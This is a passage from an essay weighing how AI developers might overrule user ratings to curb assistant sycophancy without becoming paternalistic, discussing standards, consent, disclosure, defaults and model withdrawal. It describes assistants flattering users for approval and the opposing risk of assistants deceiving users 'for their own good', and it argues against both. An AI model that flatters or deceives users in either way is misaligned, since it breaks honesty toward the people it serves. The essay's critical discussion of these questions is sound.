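Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with agreed standards for a good assistant. A developer could then overrule ratings without having to know what is good for Nora. A system with a narrower job would have to meet the standards of that job instead.

Professionals already work like this. A doctor may refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a cold because it would be bad medicine, without claiming authority over the patient's life. Similarly, a developer could train away flattery because good assistants don't flatter. This seems a better reason than a guess about Nora's inner preferences, though the standards of a role can themselves be paternalistic, as doctors' standards often used to be. Developers also currently write the standards for assistants largely by themselves, so the agreement that is supposed to justify those standards mostly doesn't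 exist.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing, but with users and communities deciding what that means. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorizes a system to help them act in line with their deeper goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets those goals. One user could ask for an assistant that just follows instructions, and another could ask for an assistant that challenges them.

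This works for Nora's rule about messages after ten at night until she tries to cancel it at midnight. The developer then has to decide whether her earlier rule or her later request should take priority. Her choices alone can't settle that, just as the choices of the man who took his phone to bed couldn't settle his case. Most users will also never tell an assistant what flourishing means to them, and the developer still has to decide how to treat them.

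### Aspirations instead of ratings

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject pooled preferences as a target. People say they want assistants to be accurate and honest, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train assistants to solve the user's actual problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Assistants could still adapt to different cultures and values within those limits.

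Kazeev and Phan's most useful point is that training an assistant only for good outcomes, instead of approval, would teach it to deceive people for their own good. People often do better with somewhat inflated beliefs about themselves. An assistant that exaggerates a patient's chances may get him to take his medicine, and one that leaves out the good news may get a woman to abandon a doomed business plan. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images", since one deceives for approval and the other for results. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The assistant may choose what to emphasize and when to mention something, as a tactful doctor does, but it may not make things up.

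Honesty of this kind limits both the flatterer and the paternalist without much interference. The novelist with the dull manuscript has a right to decide whether to keep writing, but that hardly entitles him to be told the book is brilliant.

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that accuracy, honesty and their other standards are Western values presented as neutral ones. They admit that their defence comes from a tradition, but reply that accuracy is judged against reality and competence against results, whereas a norm about gender roles is judged only against what people happen to think. This reply works better for accuracy than for competence, because the results they would use to judge advice include "relational repair". For Nora, that would assume that she ought to repair things with her sister, when an honest argument or some distance might be better. Kazeev and Phan sensibly say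 that the user's own goal should determine how advice is measured, but Nora is asking partly because she doesn't know her goal.

### What the developer gains

Developers have money at stake whether they follow ratings or overrule them. People involved in training GPT-4o told the *Journal* that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained the model on their choices. OpenAI staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users. A company that follows ratings can describe a commercial strategy as respect for what people want. But a company can also save money by retiring an old model, or reduce its legal risk by making an assistant more guarded, and describe either decision as concern for users' well-being.

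In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) warns that self-interested companies could exploit people's biases through AI systems that guide their choices, and he calls for legal safeguards. The Model Spec bars the assistant from adopting revenue for OpenAI as its own goal. That constrains what the assistant says to Nora, but OpenAI still decides which assistant to offer her. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude is central to the company's commercial success.

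Developers that overrule ratings also risk losing users to competitors. Kazeev and Phan concede that users will drop an assistant that scolds them for one that doesn't. A developer's claim to be overruling ratings for users' good is therefore more believable when it loses customers by doing so, or when outsiders can check the evidence. OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being is a small step towards such checks. One member, Munmun De Choudhury, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had "kept a lot of people glued to it".

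### Consent, disclosure and settings

Consent is the most direct safeguard, since an intervention the user has agreed to isn't paternalistic. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual conditions for valid consent: the person has the capacity to decide, decides voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. Ticking a box when opening an account hardly meets the last condition, because few people read the terms and nobody can tell from them how an assistant will handle a quarrel two years later. Turning on a clearly described option such as "question my plans when I'm angry" comes much closer. Nora could even agree in advance that if she turns it off at night, the change takes effect in the morning. But consent can't help someone who is already deluded, so a developer needs a soft paternalist's justification to intervene in that case.

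Disclosure lets people contest a decision they didn't make. A developer could publish a list of the highly rated behaviours it trains away, with its reasons and the evidence that users do better without them. If OpenAI had published its concerns about containing GPT-4o's harms, users could have asked for continued access with stricter checks, and researchers could have asked how common the harms were, although disclosure would not have restored the model. A company facing 13 lawsuits has an obvious motive not to publish this, so disclosure may have to be compulsory to work.

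Reversible defaults do preserve the option. A developer could make candour the default and let Nora ask for an answer that puts only her side of the story. This differs from flattery because she would know what she was getting, as few people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. But most people never change defaults, so a bad one will affect most users however easy it is to turn off.

Letting users set an assistant's tone is easier to defend than letting them set how much it agrees with them. Agreement made people less willing to make amends in those experiments and warmth didn't, so a developer can let users choose as much warmth as they like, although warmth may still increase their attachment to the assistant. OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm are therefore reasonable, but they don't replace a particular model. One protester in Lai's study, who had named the assistant Rui,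 wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

For people like this, the way a developer withdraws a model also matters. Lai suggests archives, continued access for those who want it, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to another model. Manzini and colleagues give a reason to take these measures seriously, since they count it as a risk when an assistant creates dependence without adequate commitment to the user's needs. A developer that has encouraged people to rely on a model for a year is less free to drop it at short notice than to decline to launch a new one.

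A developer that overrules ratings for users' benefit should also check whether users benefited. It could make the more candid assistant the default for a random half of its users, let anyone switch, and ask both halves three months later how they were doing. If Ines had tried both assistants and still preferred the answer without the scan, the developer would have a stronger reason to respect her choice than it had when she first clicked. It would also learn from the follow-up whether people who got the fuller answer were in less pain.
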